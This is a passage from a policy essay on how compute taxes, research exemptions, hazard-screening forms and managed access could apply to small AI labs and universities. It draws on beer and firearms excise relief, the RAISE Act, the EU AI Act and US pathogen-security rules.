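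To apply such rules, a tax office would need to know who owns each developer, which models it trains with others, and how much computation each partner contributed. TTB expects breweries that share an allowance to keep their contract and daily production records, but similar record-keeping could be too much for a three-person startup. It would also be pointless if the startup and its partners together used less than 10^24 FLOP, since none of them would owe anything. For most startups, a signed statement that their combined use was below that amount should be enough.

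Grouping related companies matters more for safety duties, because much more than $100,000 may be at stake and a large company could otherwise release a risky model through an exempt subsidiary. But a 50% ownership test would miss a cloud company that owned 30% of a startup and supplied all its chips, so a safety law might need a lower percentage or a rule based on who pays for the training.

An AI startup would also lose its exemption from safety duties if a frontier company bought it. An American craft brewer can lose its lower excise rates in the same way, partway through a year, when a large drinks company buys it, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. Britain's three-year transition would make little sense for such a startup, because its new owner already has people who can do the safety work.

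None of these rules would affect a small, independent lab that trains a dangerous model, because there is no other company to group it with.

### The fiftieth gun

Under the Internal Revenue Code, American gun makers and importers pay a federal excise tax of 10% on pistols and revolvers and 11% on other firearms. A 2005 law exempted the guns of anyone who makes or imports fewer than 50 a year. The exemption (text in Tax Notes' *Sec. 4182 Exemptions*) counts related firms together, as the beer relief does.

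Unlike the beer relief, the firearms exemption disappears entirely once a maker reaches 50 guns in a year. A gunsmith who makes 49 rifles and sells them for $1,000 each owes nothing, but one who makes and sells 50 owes $5,500. If the gunsmith earns $200 on each rifle before tax and can't raise the price, it would take 109 rifles to earn as much as 49 did. Delaying sales doesn't avoid the tax, because the exemption depends on when a gun was made. In an official example reproduced in vLex's *Firearms*, a company sells 120 guns in 2009, of which it made 50 in 2006, 50 in 2007 and 20 in 2008. It owes tax on the 100 made in 2006 and 2007.

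The exemption removes only the tax. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of making guns for sale needs a federal licence, must put a serial number on each gun and must keep records of where it went. A gunsmith who sells ten rifles a year has these duties too. Machine guns, silencers and a few other weapons come under a stricter law, the National Firearms Act. Its text, published by the federal firearms bureau, ATF, sets a lower yearly operating tax for small businesses with receipts under $500,000, but requires every maker, importer and dealer to register, whatever their size.

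These duties apply to people who make guns as a business, so a hobbyist who makes one for personal use generally needs no federal licence. Few people can do much harm with a hobbyist's gun that stays at home. But a university lab that gives its model away isn't in business either, so an AI licensing rule with the same wording would miss the labs whose models spread most freely.

### Relief from the tax and relief from oversight

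British brewers who get relief are also still supervised. They need official approval to brew, must keep records of everything they produce, and must work out their own relief rate before each production year, according to the tax authority's guide *Beer production in the UK*. The 2023 law denies relief on anything made in Britain without the required approval. Nuclear and drug regulators similarly reduce small firms' fees but still review their work.

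Cider was an exception. When HM Treasury reviewed the beer scheme in 2021, cidermakers producing less than 70 hectolitres a year paid no duty and did not have to register, so the government gave up both the revenue and a record of who they were. That seems fine for cider, because 70 hectolitres is only about 12,000 pints, and any harm a maker of that size could cause would be small and local.

For small AI labs, the tax return is more worth dropping than the tax, because filing costs far more than the tax on a small training run. But governments also use tax returns to learn which taxpayers exist, so exempting small labs from filing could leave regulators with no list of them. A one-page notice naming the lab, the type of model and its release plan would cost little and give a safety regulator more information than the tax return would.

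Britain can enforce registration partly by threatening to withdraw relief, which was worth about £200,000 a year to a brewery making 5,000 hectolitres. The same threat would be useless against a lab whose relief is worth $100. A requirement to notify would need its own penalty, preferably in the safety law rather than the tax law.

### A compute tax with a free first 10^24 FLOP

The table shows the compute tax with and without an allowance of 10^24 FLOP, for developers that each train one model in a year.

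| Training FLOP | Tax without allowance | Tax with allowance | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 10^24 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 1.01 × 10^24 | $101,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 10^25 | $1 million | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| 10^27 | $100 million | $99.9 million | $100,000 |

A lab saves at most $100,000 per run and pays tax only on the amount above the allowance. If it goes 1% over, it pays $1,000. With a cliff at the same point, the whole run would be taxed and the lab would pay $101,000.

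The British experience suggests checking the compute tax for a growth trap too, since the rate on extra computation jumps from zero to the full rate at 10^24 FLOP. If a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $200 million, as assumed earlier, each further 10^24 costs $2 million, and the tax adds $100,000, or 5%. British brewers faced a jump of about 30%, and even that left no visible bulge. A taper would therefore add complexity to the compute tax for very little benefit. Copying the American upper limit would not be worthwhile either, because denying the allowance to 20 large developers would raise only $2 million a year and create a new threshold to enforce.

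A developer and its affiliates should share one annual allowance, as American brewers and their affiliates do, rather than get one for each training run. Otherwise a company could train 500 models with 10^24 FLOP each and pay nothing on computation that would normally incur $50 million in tax.

### Alcohol harm follows the litres

Relief for small brewers does little damage to public health because small brewers make little beer. In 2019 about 91% of British breweries made 5,000 hectolitres or less. Even if each had made the maximum for its size band, together they would have brewed about 2.5 million hectolitres, or 7% of the beer brewed in the country. The true share was probably much lower. Halving the duty on that beer may lead people to drink slightly more, but many of its buyers would otherwise have bought another brewer's beer. A contaminated batch could poison some customers, but only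 until it ran out.

The comparison with AI fails for the same reason as the one with the EU's carbon levy, because a small lab's share of the danger can be far larger than its share of the computation. Its model may also have no substitute and would then add to the total harm, whereas a pint from a small brewery replaces some of the harm from other drinks.

Guns are a closer comparison to AI models than beer is. Most guns do no harm and a few do a great deal, and nobody can tell which ones will from the size of the manufacturer. The law therefore gives every commercial maker the same basic duties and uses serial numbers to trace each gun. Copies of an open model have no serial numbers, so most of the oversight has to happen before release.

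The compute allowance would still be safe to grant, even to a lab with a dangerous model, because a $100 tax would not have stopped the lab from releasing it. But relief from a charge based on expected harm should not extend to dangerous models, because it would spare the lab in the first section the $10 million bill that gave it a reason to hold the model back.

Britain's relief for small alcohol producers excludes drinks of 8.5% or stronger, however little a producer makes, so a small whisky distillery pays the full rate. A harm-based AI tax could similarly give small developers a discount on ordinary models but not on listed types, such as tools that predict immune escape.

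## Treating universities and openly published research

A legislature can also exempt developers by status, which covers a type of organisation such as a university, or by purpose, which covers an activity such as scientific research, whoever does it. New York's RAISE Act relies mostly on status, and the EU's AI Act mostly on the purpose of the work. The choice makes a large difference to spinouts, nonprofits and labs that publish their models.

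### The wording in New York and the EU

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *The RAISE Act*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the law exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York State" to the extent that they "are engaging in academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". It also exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities, whether or not it is doing research. Gluck points out that California's SB 53 has no exemption for universities.

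New York's exemption for universities has little effect at present, because the law starts at 10^26 FLOP of training compute and few universities could spend $200 million on one training run. The same wording would matter much more in a law with a lower threshold. The exemption is so broad that a university would not even have to report a serious safety incident. Without any exemption, though, many universities that trained such a model would count as large developers. The $500 million test counts all revenue, so tuition fees and hospital bills could put a university over it even if its AI lab earned nothing.

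Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes models and systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research ...". It separately excludes research, testing and development before anyone markets the model or puts it to use, except for tests in real-world conditions. An explanatory passage in the Act adds that developers have to comply once they put a resulting system on the market. Open-source systems are also mostly exempt, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits or fall under its transparency rules.

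### Five hard cases

The table shows how I expect the exemptions to apply to a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which is enough for either law to cover it.

| Case | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A New York university keeps the model for its own research | Exempt | Exempt |
| A university and a company train the model together | University exempt for its academic research, company covered | Probably covered from release |
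| A nonprofit institute trains the model for research | Covered | Exempt until release |
| A spinout takes over a university's finished model and sells it | Possibly nobody covered | Spinout probably covered |
| A New York university publishes the weights for anyone to use | Probably exempt | Disputed |

If a university and a company train a model together, New York officials would have to divide one training run into an academic part and a commercial part, which would be difficult. The company might ask the university to do the training and describe all of it as research. The law's definition of a "person" includes a group of people acting together, so a court could perhaps treat the project as a separate developer with no exemption.

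In the EU, a model that researchers build with a company would probably fail the "sole purpose" test if it might also help the company develop products. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn that researchers with company partners often cannot foresee when their work will fail this test. Companies may also try to exploit the research exemption. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* lists hypothetical methods, such as splitting a model across several systems or deploying it offshore.

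Exemptions based on an institution's status can be arbitrary. In New York, a nonprofit institute with 40 biologists gets no exemption, while a university across the street doing the same work does. A private university in another state also gets no exemption if its model operates in New York. A public university in another state might still fall outside the law, because the law's definition of a developer seems to leave out government bodies.

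Spinouts may be a gap in New York's law. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use the threshold amount of computation on it. A spinout that receives a finished model has done neither, and the university that trained it is exempt. The legislature's June 2025 version would have covered some spinouts. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, it would have treated anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights in a model, from a seller who kept none, as a large developer. The final text has no such clause, and even the old one would have missed many spinouts, because universities often license their inventions and keep ownership. It would be simpler to give the duties to whoever offers the model commercially. The EU comes close to this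 by defining a provider to include an organisation that has a model developed and markets it under its own name.

### When a lab posts its weights online

Of these cases, open publication matters most for safety, because it is what university labs do most and nobody can reverse it. Whether New York's exemption covers it depends on whether posting a model's weights counts as academic research. Most computer scientists would say it does, since leading conferences encourage it. If it does, a university could publish a dangerous frontier model without reporting anything to the state.

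Wernick and Meding think the research exemption in the EU's AI Act may not cover publishing a model. The exemption mentions only putting a model into service, which means supplying it directly to a user or using it oneself. Publishing looks more like placing a model on the market, which can include giving it away if the developer does so "in the course of a commercial activity". EU guidance on product law interprets that phrase broadly enough to include some supplies by nonprofits, depending on how regular they are and what the supplier intends, but not occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists.

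They also give three arguments against their own reading. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, a researcher who shares a model is arguably not engaged in commerce, and the Act is partly a product safety law, while research is not a product. They reply that the Act already protects science through specific exemptions, which don't cover publication. I find them convincing about the words "put into service" but less so about commerce, because a lab that gives away one model seems closer to the charity than to a business. Until a court or the European Commission settles the question, a university's lawyers can't be sure, and fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million.

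This uncertainty affects the wrong labs if the aim is to prevent catastrophes. A group that publishes a system for marking exams has reason to worry, because education is on the Act's high-risk list. But a model of how viruses escape immunity is neither general-purpose nor on that list, so the group that publishes it probably has no duties as a provider, with or without a research exemption.

Wernick and Meding advise researchers to publish only models rather than complete systems, to state that the model is for scientific research, and to make users agree to that purpose before downloading it. These steps may reduce a lab's legal risk, but they would hardly slow an attacker, who can agree and download the model anyway. Wernick and Meding accept that such disclaimers don't work for a model with obvious risks to health or safety.

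### What two security laws did to anthrax and Ebola research

American rules on dangerous pathogens give some idea of how safety rules affect university science. From 1997, laboratories had to register only if they sent or received a listed pathogen. After letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in 2001, Congress passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that barred certain people from handling listed pathogens, required every laboratory that held them to register, and introduced security checks and inspections.

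Dias and colleagues (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws. They divided the number of scientific papers by American research funding. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The paper counts below come from Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
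|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of a *Klebsiella* paper rose too, so the laws can't explain the whole increase for anthrax and Ebola. If the same general trend affected all three, an increase of about 3.7-fold remains for anthrax and about 1.5-fold for Ebola.

Morse doubts that the rules caused all of this. Dias and colleagues did not account for the kind of research being done, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive. Universities had also begun to charge more of their researchers' salaries to grants, although this should have affected *Klebsiella* research as well. Morse helped lead the committee behind the original pathogen rules and so is not neutral, but the objections are reasonable. Another objection is that funding rose sharply after 2001, and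 a new laboratory may spend money for years before it publishes much.

The laws did not shrink the field. The number of papers published each year rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists joined, though many didn't stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

Researchers still complained about the burden. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that they had to record exact volumes even when moving samples between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, said she had needed about a month to get into the highest-security laboratory in 1998. A newcomer now waited six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one. Morse cites surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which about 40% of researchers said they had spent research money on the required security. Yet in a later survey,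 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these pathogens.

A compute tax or a one-page notice would be far lighter than this, since neither requires guards, walls or background checks. The anthrax figures are therefore a poor guide to what either would cost a lab. They are more relevant to a rule requiring labs to secure their weights and vet every user, though even that would not require high-security buildings.

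The pathogen rules were also too uniform at first. The 2005 version applied the same controls to every listed pathogen, which made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. A 2010 executive order told officials to identify the most dangerous ones, and they chose 13 for extra security. An AI law could make this kind of distinction from the start.

### Engineered mice and Celera's genes

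Safety rules could also slow science by making researchers share less. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied the opposite kind of change. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements that limited the intellectual property restrictions on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. The researchers linked mice to the papers associated with them and tracked later research that used them. They then compared mice under the agreements with other engineered mice, before and after the change. For example, if yearly follow-on papers rose from 10 to 15 for the first group and from 10 to 12 for the second, they would attribute three of the five extra papers to the agreements.

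They found a significant increase in follow-on research, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of ideas. In the published version, Murray and colleagues add that openness attracted new researchers and did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. The method assumes that both groups of mice would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption might be wrong if the agreements covered mice that were about to become popular anyway.

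Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the effects of a company holding back data. Around 2000, the public Human Genome Project and a private firm, Celera, were both sequencing human genes. Because they used different approaches, each sequenced some genes before the other did, as NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* explains. Celera kept intellectual property rights over the genes it sequenced first for up to two years, until the public project sequenced them again. Williams compared later work on the two sets of genes and found that Celera's rights had reduced research and product development by 20–30%. The gap lasted after the genes became public. The result held across a range of statistical methods, which makes it less likely that Celera's genes were just less interesting to begin with.

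The restrictions on mice and genes in these two studies were not much like a tax or a filing duty. They affected the people who wanted to use the mice and genes, whereas a compute tax falls on the lab that trains a model. Once the lab has paid, other researchers can use the published model as freely as they could without the tax. The studies are relevant only if a rule leads labs to withhold their models or restrict who can use them.

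In that case, Williams's figures help to estimate the cost. Suppose a model would be worth $5 million to other researchers, as in an earlier example, and restricting it reduces that value by 20–30%, or $1 million to $1.5 million. If the safety rule also costs the lab $150,000 and halves the chance of a $100 billion loss, the rule is worth having only if the model's yearly risk is above roughly 23 to 33 in a million. Without the loss to other researchers, the break-even risk was 3 in a million. Applying a result about genes to AI models is a big assumption, though.

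Williams's result also suggests that delays can do lasting damage, since Celera held its genes for two years at most and the effect continued afterward. A two-year safety review could do similar damage, though a two-week review would probably do very little.

### The case for a broad academic exemption

One argument for an exemption is that a lab earns nothing when it gives a model away. As in the earlier example, it may drop a model worth $5 million to other people because complying would cost more than the $60,000 the model is worth to the lab. A company selling an equally valuable model could collect some of that $5 million from its customers, so it would be more likely to comply.

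Open publication also lets other scientists check results and find faults that the lab missed. If a paper reports that a model predicts dangerous mutations with 90% accuracy, outsiders can't test this properly without the model or the code and data to rebuild it.

Open models can help defenders too. Vaccine designers can use a model of immune escape to prepare for new variants, and volunteers who maintain free software can look for flaws with a model they don't have to pay for. According to Morse, Casadevall and Relman similarly suggested that the rules on listed pathogens might hinder work on treatments and so leave society more vulnerable to attacks and natural epidemics. They also noted that people with some microbiological training can isolate many of these pathogens from nature, so controlling laboratory stocks achieves less. Likewise, controlling a university's model achieves little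 if attackers can easily get an equally good one.

Universities are also badly placed to handle complicated rules. Wernick and Meding argue that researchers lack the time, money and legal expertise, and want research institutions to have the help that the AI Act gives small companies. In *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, a 2018 study of American biosecurity policies, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues warn that institutions spend time reviewing every research proposal, not just the ones a policy covers, and that documenting exemptions also takes work. A simple exemption based on status would require less of this work, because a university can prove that it is accredited much faster than it can prove that 200 models are harmless.

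### Paying for research without giving up oversight

Most of these arguments are better reasons to fund research than to stop supervising it. Suppose two labs each want to publish a model worth $5 million to other people. One model adds $1 million of expected harm and the other adds $10 million. An academic exemption lets both labs publish, and society can expect a net loss of $5 million on the second model. If the government instead gave each lab a $5 million grant for publishing and charged it for the expected harm, the first lab would gain $4 million by publishing and the second would lose $5 million, so only the first would publish.

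No government can measure benefits and harms that accurately, but it can still keep payment separate from oversight. The rough screening described earlier flagged 169 of 1,131 biological tools, and applying a $150,000 safety rule to all 169 cost about $25 million. Research funders could pay that instead of the labs. Berger and colleagues similarly suggest dedicated funding for compliance in pathogen research, because they found that taking the money from research grants can stop scientists from finishing their projects.

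A grant can pay for an expert's time, but it can't make up for the six months a doctoral student spends waiting for approval. Some labs also work without outside funding and might not apply for any. Requiring a notice, with a short deadline for the regulator to object, would cause less delay than requiring a licence. For most models, the notice could be a few lines long.

The anthrax letters show why a regulator might want that notice from universities as well. After the attacks, the FBI asked for a list of all laboratories that held anthrax. Morse writes that the list was probably incomplete because only laboratories that had transferred the bacterium since April 1997 had to register. New York's exemption could leave officials with the same problem if a university's model contributed to an attack.

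The FBI eventually identified the culprit as Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 30 years at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. One case is weak evidence about researchers in general, and Ivins worked for the army rather than a university. But it is a good reason not to assume that research institutions are safe because they are respectable. With open weights, the main concern is what strangers will do with the model, and the developer's good character has no effect on that.

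Open models have defensive benefits, but these vary by model. Volunteers with little money may be able to repair a software flaw within days of a model finding it, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer than downloading a biology model. A blanket exemption treats both kinds of model alike. Wernick and Meding want more freedom for researchers but do not rule out controls on dangerous knowledge. They ask that any safeguards fit the way AI researchers work, rather than impose duties meant for manufacturers. A legislature could do this by exempting academic labs from the tax and from routine duties, but still requiring a notice and a hazard test before they publish a model with a listed capability.

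### Would labs publish less, move abroad or join large companies?

The effect on publication depends on when a lab has to pay. A lab owes a compute tax as soon as it trains a model, whether or not it publishes the weights, so the tax gives it no reason to keep them private. But it can avoid a charge on release by publishing the paper without the model. That is the intended result if the model is dangerous, but if the same charge applies to harmless models, researchers lose access to them with no gain in safety.

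Researchers might also switch to other topics. Laboratories, universities and companies told Berger and colleagues that delays could lead scientists to choose work that the rules didn't cover, and that costs and paperwork had contributed to some institutions' decisions to stop supporting research on listed pathogens. These accounts came from a limited number of people, and Berger and colleagues did not try to measure how common such decisions were. The accounts can be true even though the total number of anthrax and Ebola papers rose, because new money brought in other laboratories.

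A new rule can also cause problems before it takes effect. Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their collections of microbes rather than register them. Morse thinks the evidence for this is weak, and adds that officials worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere. An AI lab facing a deadline could delete a model, but it could also publish it the week before. A legislature could prevent this by applying the notice requirement as soon as it passes the law.

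Berger and colleagues also warn that trained people may take their skills to other countries, though they do not count how many have. Moving abroad would not always free an AI lab from regulation, because the EU's law can apply to developers anywhere if they put a covered model on the EU market, and New York's applies to models that operate in the state. A lab could avoid a compute tax more easily by staying where it was and renting computers abroad, but a small lab would owe too little tax to make this worthwhile.

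Strict rules could push small labs towards large companies that already have lawyers and safety staff. Dias and colleagues found no such concentration in pathogen research, which spread to more institutions after the laws, although the extra funding probably helped. For AI, the effect depends largely on who is exempt. If universities are exempt and companies are not, as in New York, a lab has a reason to stay independent, because taking on a corporate partner may bring its model under the law. If neither is exempt, the lab has the same duties with or without a partner, and a company that will do the paperwork becomes more attractive. A compliance office shared by several universities could offer the same help without the need for a corporate partner.

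## Keeping dangerous models in view when their developers pay nothing

A legislature that exempts small developers from a compute tax can still screen their models for danger in two stages. It first lists fields of concern, such as the design of proteins and viruses or the automated discovery of software flaws. Every developer in a listed field must fill in a short form before releasing a model, even if it is too small to owe the tax. A regulator then applies a hazard test to the answers, and only models that fail the test come under the full safety duties. Similarly, American gun makers too small to owe excise tax still need a licence.

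### What to ask a six-person lab

The form will work best if a lab can fill it in from its own paper, without predicting what strangers might do with the model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) criticize American policies on risky biology for making scientists judge whether they can "reasonably" anticipate a more infectious pathogen. They want technical rules that leave little to local judgement. Their own draft categories use much the same wording, but they want experts to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities.

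Asking developers how much computation they used for training would be a poor way to identify dangerous models. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) reports 1.38 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures, and 2.14 × 10^20 for RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. RFdiffusion used about 1/645 as much computation, yet Rivera thinks its ability to design proteins could create greater hazards.

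*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), suggests better questions. It would rate a tool with an ability that an attacker could misuse as riskier if its developer trained it on new experimental data, if it produces working designs very unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. A developer knows all of this about its own model. The developer of a cyber model could similarly say whether it trained the model to write working exploits and whether it removed the original model's refusals.

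The calculator that RAND plans for developers could do part of this job. A developer would enter the model's characteristics and release plans, and get back a risk estimate with pointers to voluntary safeguards. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate, which seems wise, because a lab that needed a low score to avoid $150,000 of duties could keep adjusting its answers until it got one.

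### Screening 1,196 models

Suppose a regulator screens 1,196 models, the number Epoch AI catalogued, at $2,000 each, counting the lab's time and the regulator's. Screening then costs $2.4 million. Suppose also that 2% of the models, or 24, are dangerous, and that each adds a yearly chance of 10 in a million of a $100 billion loss. If the full duties cost $150,000 per model and halve that chance, covering one dangerous model prevents $500,000 of expected harm, a net benefit of $350,000. Covering all 24 yields $8.4 million, or $6 million after subtracting the cost of screening.

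The scheme breaks even when the share of dangerous models is

$2,000 ÷ $350,000,

or about 0.6%. That is seven models out of 1,196. The earlier extrapolation from RAND's ratings suggested that about 7% of biological tools might deserve a red rating. Even if only one in twelve of those were really dangerous, the form would roughly pay for itself.

All this assumes that the form sorts the models perfectly. The table shows what happens when it doesn't.

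| How well the form works | Dangerous models covered | Harmless models covered | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 24 | 0 | $6.0 million |
| Misses one dangerous model in five | 19 | 0 | $4.3 million |
| Also flags 2% of harmless models | 19 | 23 | $0.8 million |
| Flags 10% of harmless models instead | 19 | 117 | –$13.3 million |
| Same, but experts review each flagged model for $5,000 | 19 | 12 | $1.8 million |

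False alarms do more damage than misses here, because there are about 49 harmless models for every dangerous one. A false alarm rate of 10% was tolerable in the earlier example, where 7% of tools were dangerous, but it is far too high when only 2% are. The last row adds the cheaper check suggested earlier, before the full duties apply. It is based on the generous assumption that the experts clear nine out of ten harmless models and never clear a dangerous one.

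The table also assigns equal risk to all 24 dangerous models. If one model accounted for half of the total risk, missing that model alone would cost nearly $6 million, almost the whole gain of the perfect scheme. A regulator could therefore report catching 23 of the 24 and still have achieved very little.

Some developers will never submit the form, because they have not heard of it or would rather not fill it in. RAND plans automated web searches that could find new biological tools almost as soon as they appear, and a specialised language model that would scan their technical descriptions and pick out those that experts should see first. A regulator could compare the resulting list with the forms it had received. If a model had been described in a published paper, the regulator could also check the form's answers against the paper. This would make it hard for a lab that wanted credit for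 its work to lie about what its model does, though a developer that published nothing could lie much more easily.

### Fifty inspectors or one

Even a good form needs the threat of a penalty behind it, and small organisations are hard to threaten. *Too Small to Regulate* (Basu and Dixit, 2017) explains why, using a model of burger shops that must follow a rule about ingredients.

A shop earns πl if it obeys the rule and a larger amount, πh, if it breaks the rule and gets away with it. A shop that an inspector catches loses everything, but no more than that, because it has nothing else to lose. If m inspectors each visit a different one of n shops at random, a shop that cheats escapes with probability (n − m) ÷ n. Cheating is a bad bet only if

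m ÷ n > (πh − πl) ÷ πh.

If cheating doubles the profit, the right-hand side is one half, so 100 independent shops need about 50 inspectors.

One inspector is enough to deter cheating if a single company owns all 100 shops and loses the profit from every one of them when any is caught. Suppose each honest shop earns 1, so the company earns 100 by obeying the rules. Cheating in one shop would raise this to 101, but the company would have a 1% chance of being caught and losing everything, so its expected profit would be 99.99. Cheating in more shops would lower it further.

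Basu and Dixit do not conclude that every industry should have one giant firm, because monopoly causes its own problems. With six inspectors, for example, their rule would allow five firms with 20 shops each. They also concede that a court might think it excessive to seize a company's entire profit over one bad shop. But the difference between 50 inspectors and one is so large that much of it would remain under a milder penalty.

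By the same formula, a cheap first stage is easier to enforce than the full duties. Suppose a lab has a project worth $200,000 to it and would lose all of that if caught. If the lab could save $150,000 by avoiding the full duties, the regulator would have to check 75% of such labs to deter evasion. If it could save only $2,000 by ignoring the form, checking 1%, or about 12 of the 1,196, would be enough.

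A law can also hold a university responsible for all its labs. A US policy on buying synthetic DNA, issued in November, takes a similar approach. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which could lose federal funding for up to five years. A legislature could therefore treat the lab as the developer for the tax, so that the lab stays exempt, but treat the university as the developer when enforcing the form.

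Holding parent institutions responsible has limits. A university can hardly watch what each doctoral student uploads the way a burger chain's manager can watch the kitchens. A university that feared losing all its grants might also forbid harmless work as a precaution. Independent startups have no parent institution to share the blame.

### Waiving the fee but keeping the review

American regulators already exempt some small organisations from fees while still overseeing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long exempted nonprofit educational institutions from most licence fees, but a university with a research reactor still needs a licence, and inspectors still visit. The exemption mainly covers the university's own research and does not extend to licences to distribute radioactive material or sell services to outsiders. An AI law could make a similar distinction, with free screening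 for models that a lab keeps and a fuller review for those it gives away.

The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, but it waives the fee for a first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees. Medical device makers pay a reduced fee if their yearly sales are no more than $100 million, and no fee for their first full approval application if sales are no more than $30 million. The agency counts affiliates' employees and sales toward these limits. A company that gets a waiver still has to show that its product is safe and effective.

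These waivers remove only the regulator's fee. A drug company still has to pay for its own trials, which usually cost far more. Likewise, if the charge for a hazard test were waived, an AI lab whose model failed would still have to pay $150,000 to meet the duties that follow, unless a research funder covered that cost.

### Letting people use a model without handing it over

Managed access is the most likely of those duties for a biological tool. Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk, with stricter checks on users at each higher level. They also distinguish between giving users the whole model (with its code, data and weights) and letting them run it on someone else's servers.

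| Risk level | Example | Who may have the whole model | Who may use it on the host's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of proteins or genomes with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | The same, if they have a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
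| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, if a specific project requires it | The same, if they have a reason |

A scientist might become an identified user by giving an institutional email address. For a higher level of access, the host might make a video call, check an identity document and look for publications. At the strictest level, it would also check the project, for example by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague. Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from the ones DNA suppliers run on their customers.

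Access through the host's servers needs fewer checks because the host can notice when someone sends thousands of unusual requests, ask what they are for, and cut the person off. A biologist without programming skills or a powerful computer could also use the model more easily through a web page. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3. It lets anyone use a hosted version but offers the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users.

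Carter and Butchello accept that running the servers and checking the users would be difficult for groups with little money or frequent staff changes, and that many developers lack the expertise even to assign a risk level. They want funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who follow the access rules, and to pay for new shared platforms where none exist. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for its own tools.

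A shared platform could have trouble winning scientists' trust. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought foreign researchers might avoid a platform run by the US government. One said scientists might not want to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Legitimacy checks also tend to favour people at famous institutions, so an honest researcher at a new institute in a poor country could struggle to pass.

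### The cost to academic groups

Rivera thinks managed access is the wrong control for today's biological design tools. Most academic groups could not afford the servers, and they would also have to build and maintain the surrounding software, probably without extra money or staff. They have no particular skill at vetting users. Scientists who can reach a model only through a server may be unable to adapt it to their own data or connect it to other software. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, researchers protested that even the peer reviewers had not seen the code. Others had already spent time rebuilding AlphaFold 2 as an open model.

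The cost objection is strong if the rule covers every tool but much weaker if it covers only a few. Suppose hosting a model and checking its users costs $50,000 a year. Covering all 1,196 models would cost about $60 million a year, but covering the 24 dangerous ones would cost $1.2 million, which a government could easily pay. Rivera recommends that the Department of Energy's national laboratories expand their computing facilities to host high-risk models for academics. The remaining disagreement with Carter and Butchello is mostly about whether any current tool is dangerous enough to need hosting and user checks. Rivera wants government and outside experts to work out first how someone could use these tools to do harm, which the hazard test would require anyway.

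Academic developers also face obstacles that money would not remove. In the post *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees welcomes Carter and Butchello's framework but worries that universities won't reward researchers for following it. Committees took years to count open-source software towards promotion, and most would still not count a managed release as a comparable achievement. Many journals and funders also expect researchers to share their models and data openly.

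This problem affects both stages of the scheme. A young scientist whose model fails the hazard test could lose a publication or a promotion, even if the government pays the whole cost of hosting. That gives the scientist a reason to fill in the form optimistically. Journals could help by accepting papers when reviewers have had full access to the model, even if the public has only hosted access. Carter and Butchello would count peer review as a legitimate reason for access.

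### Conditions on grants and data

Research funders can step in before a lab trains a model, when the plan is still easy to change. Rivera suggests that the White House science office define a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research. Reviewers would examine this research before the government awards a grant and again before the lab releases the model. Funders need no new penalties to enforce this, because they can withhold the money.

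Bloomfield and colleagues see two weaknesses in relying on funders. American biosafety rules have mostly bound those who accept government grants, so a privately funded startup can ignore them. The researchers also doubt that an agency can objectively judge the risks of work it funds. The wording of funding conditions matters too. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that a new American policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens drew a mixed response in August. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules feared that its vague language would add to the confusion.

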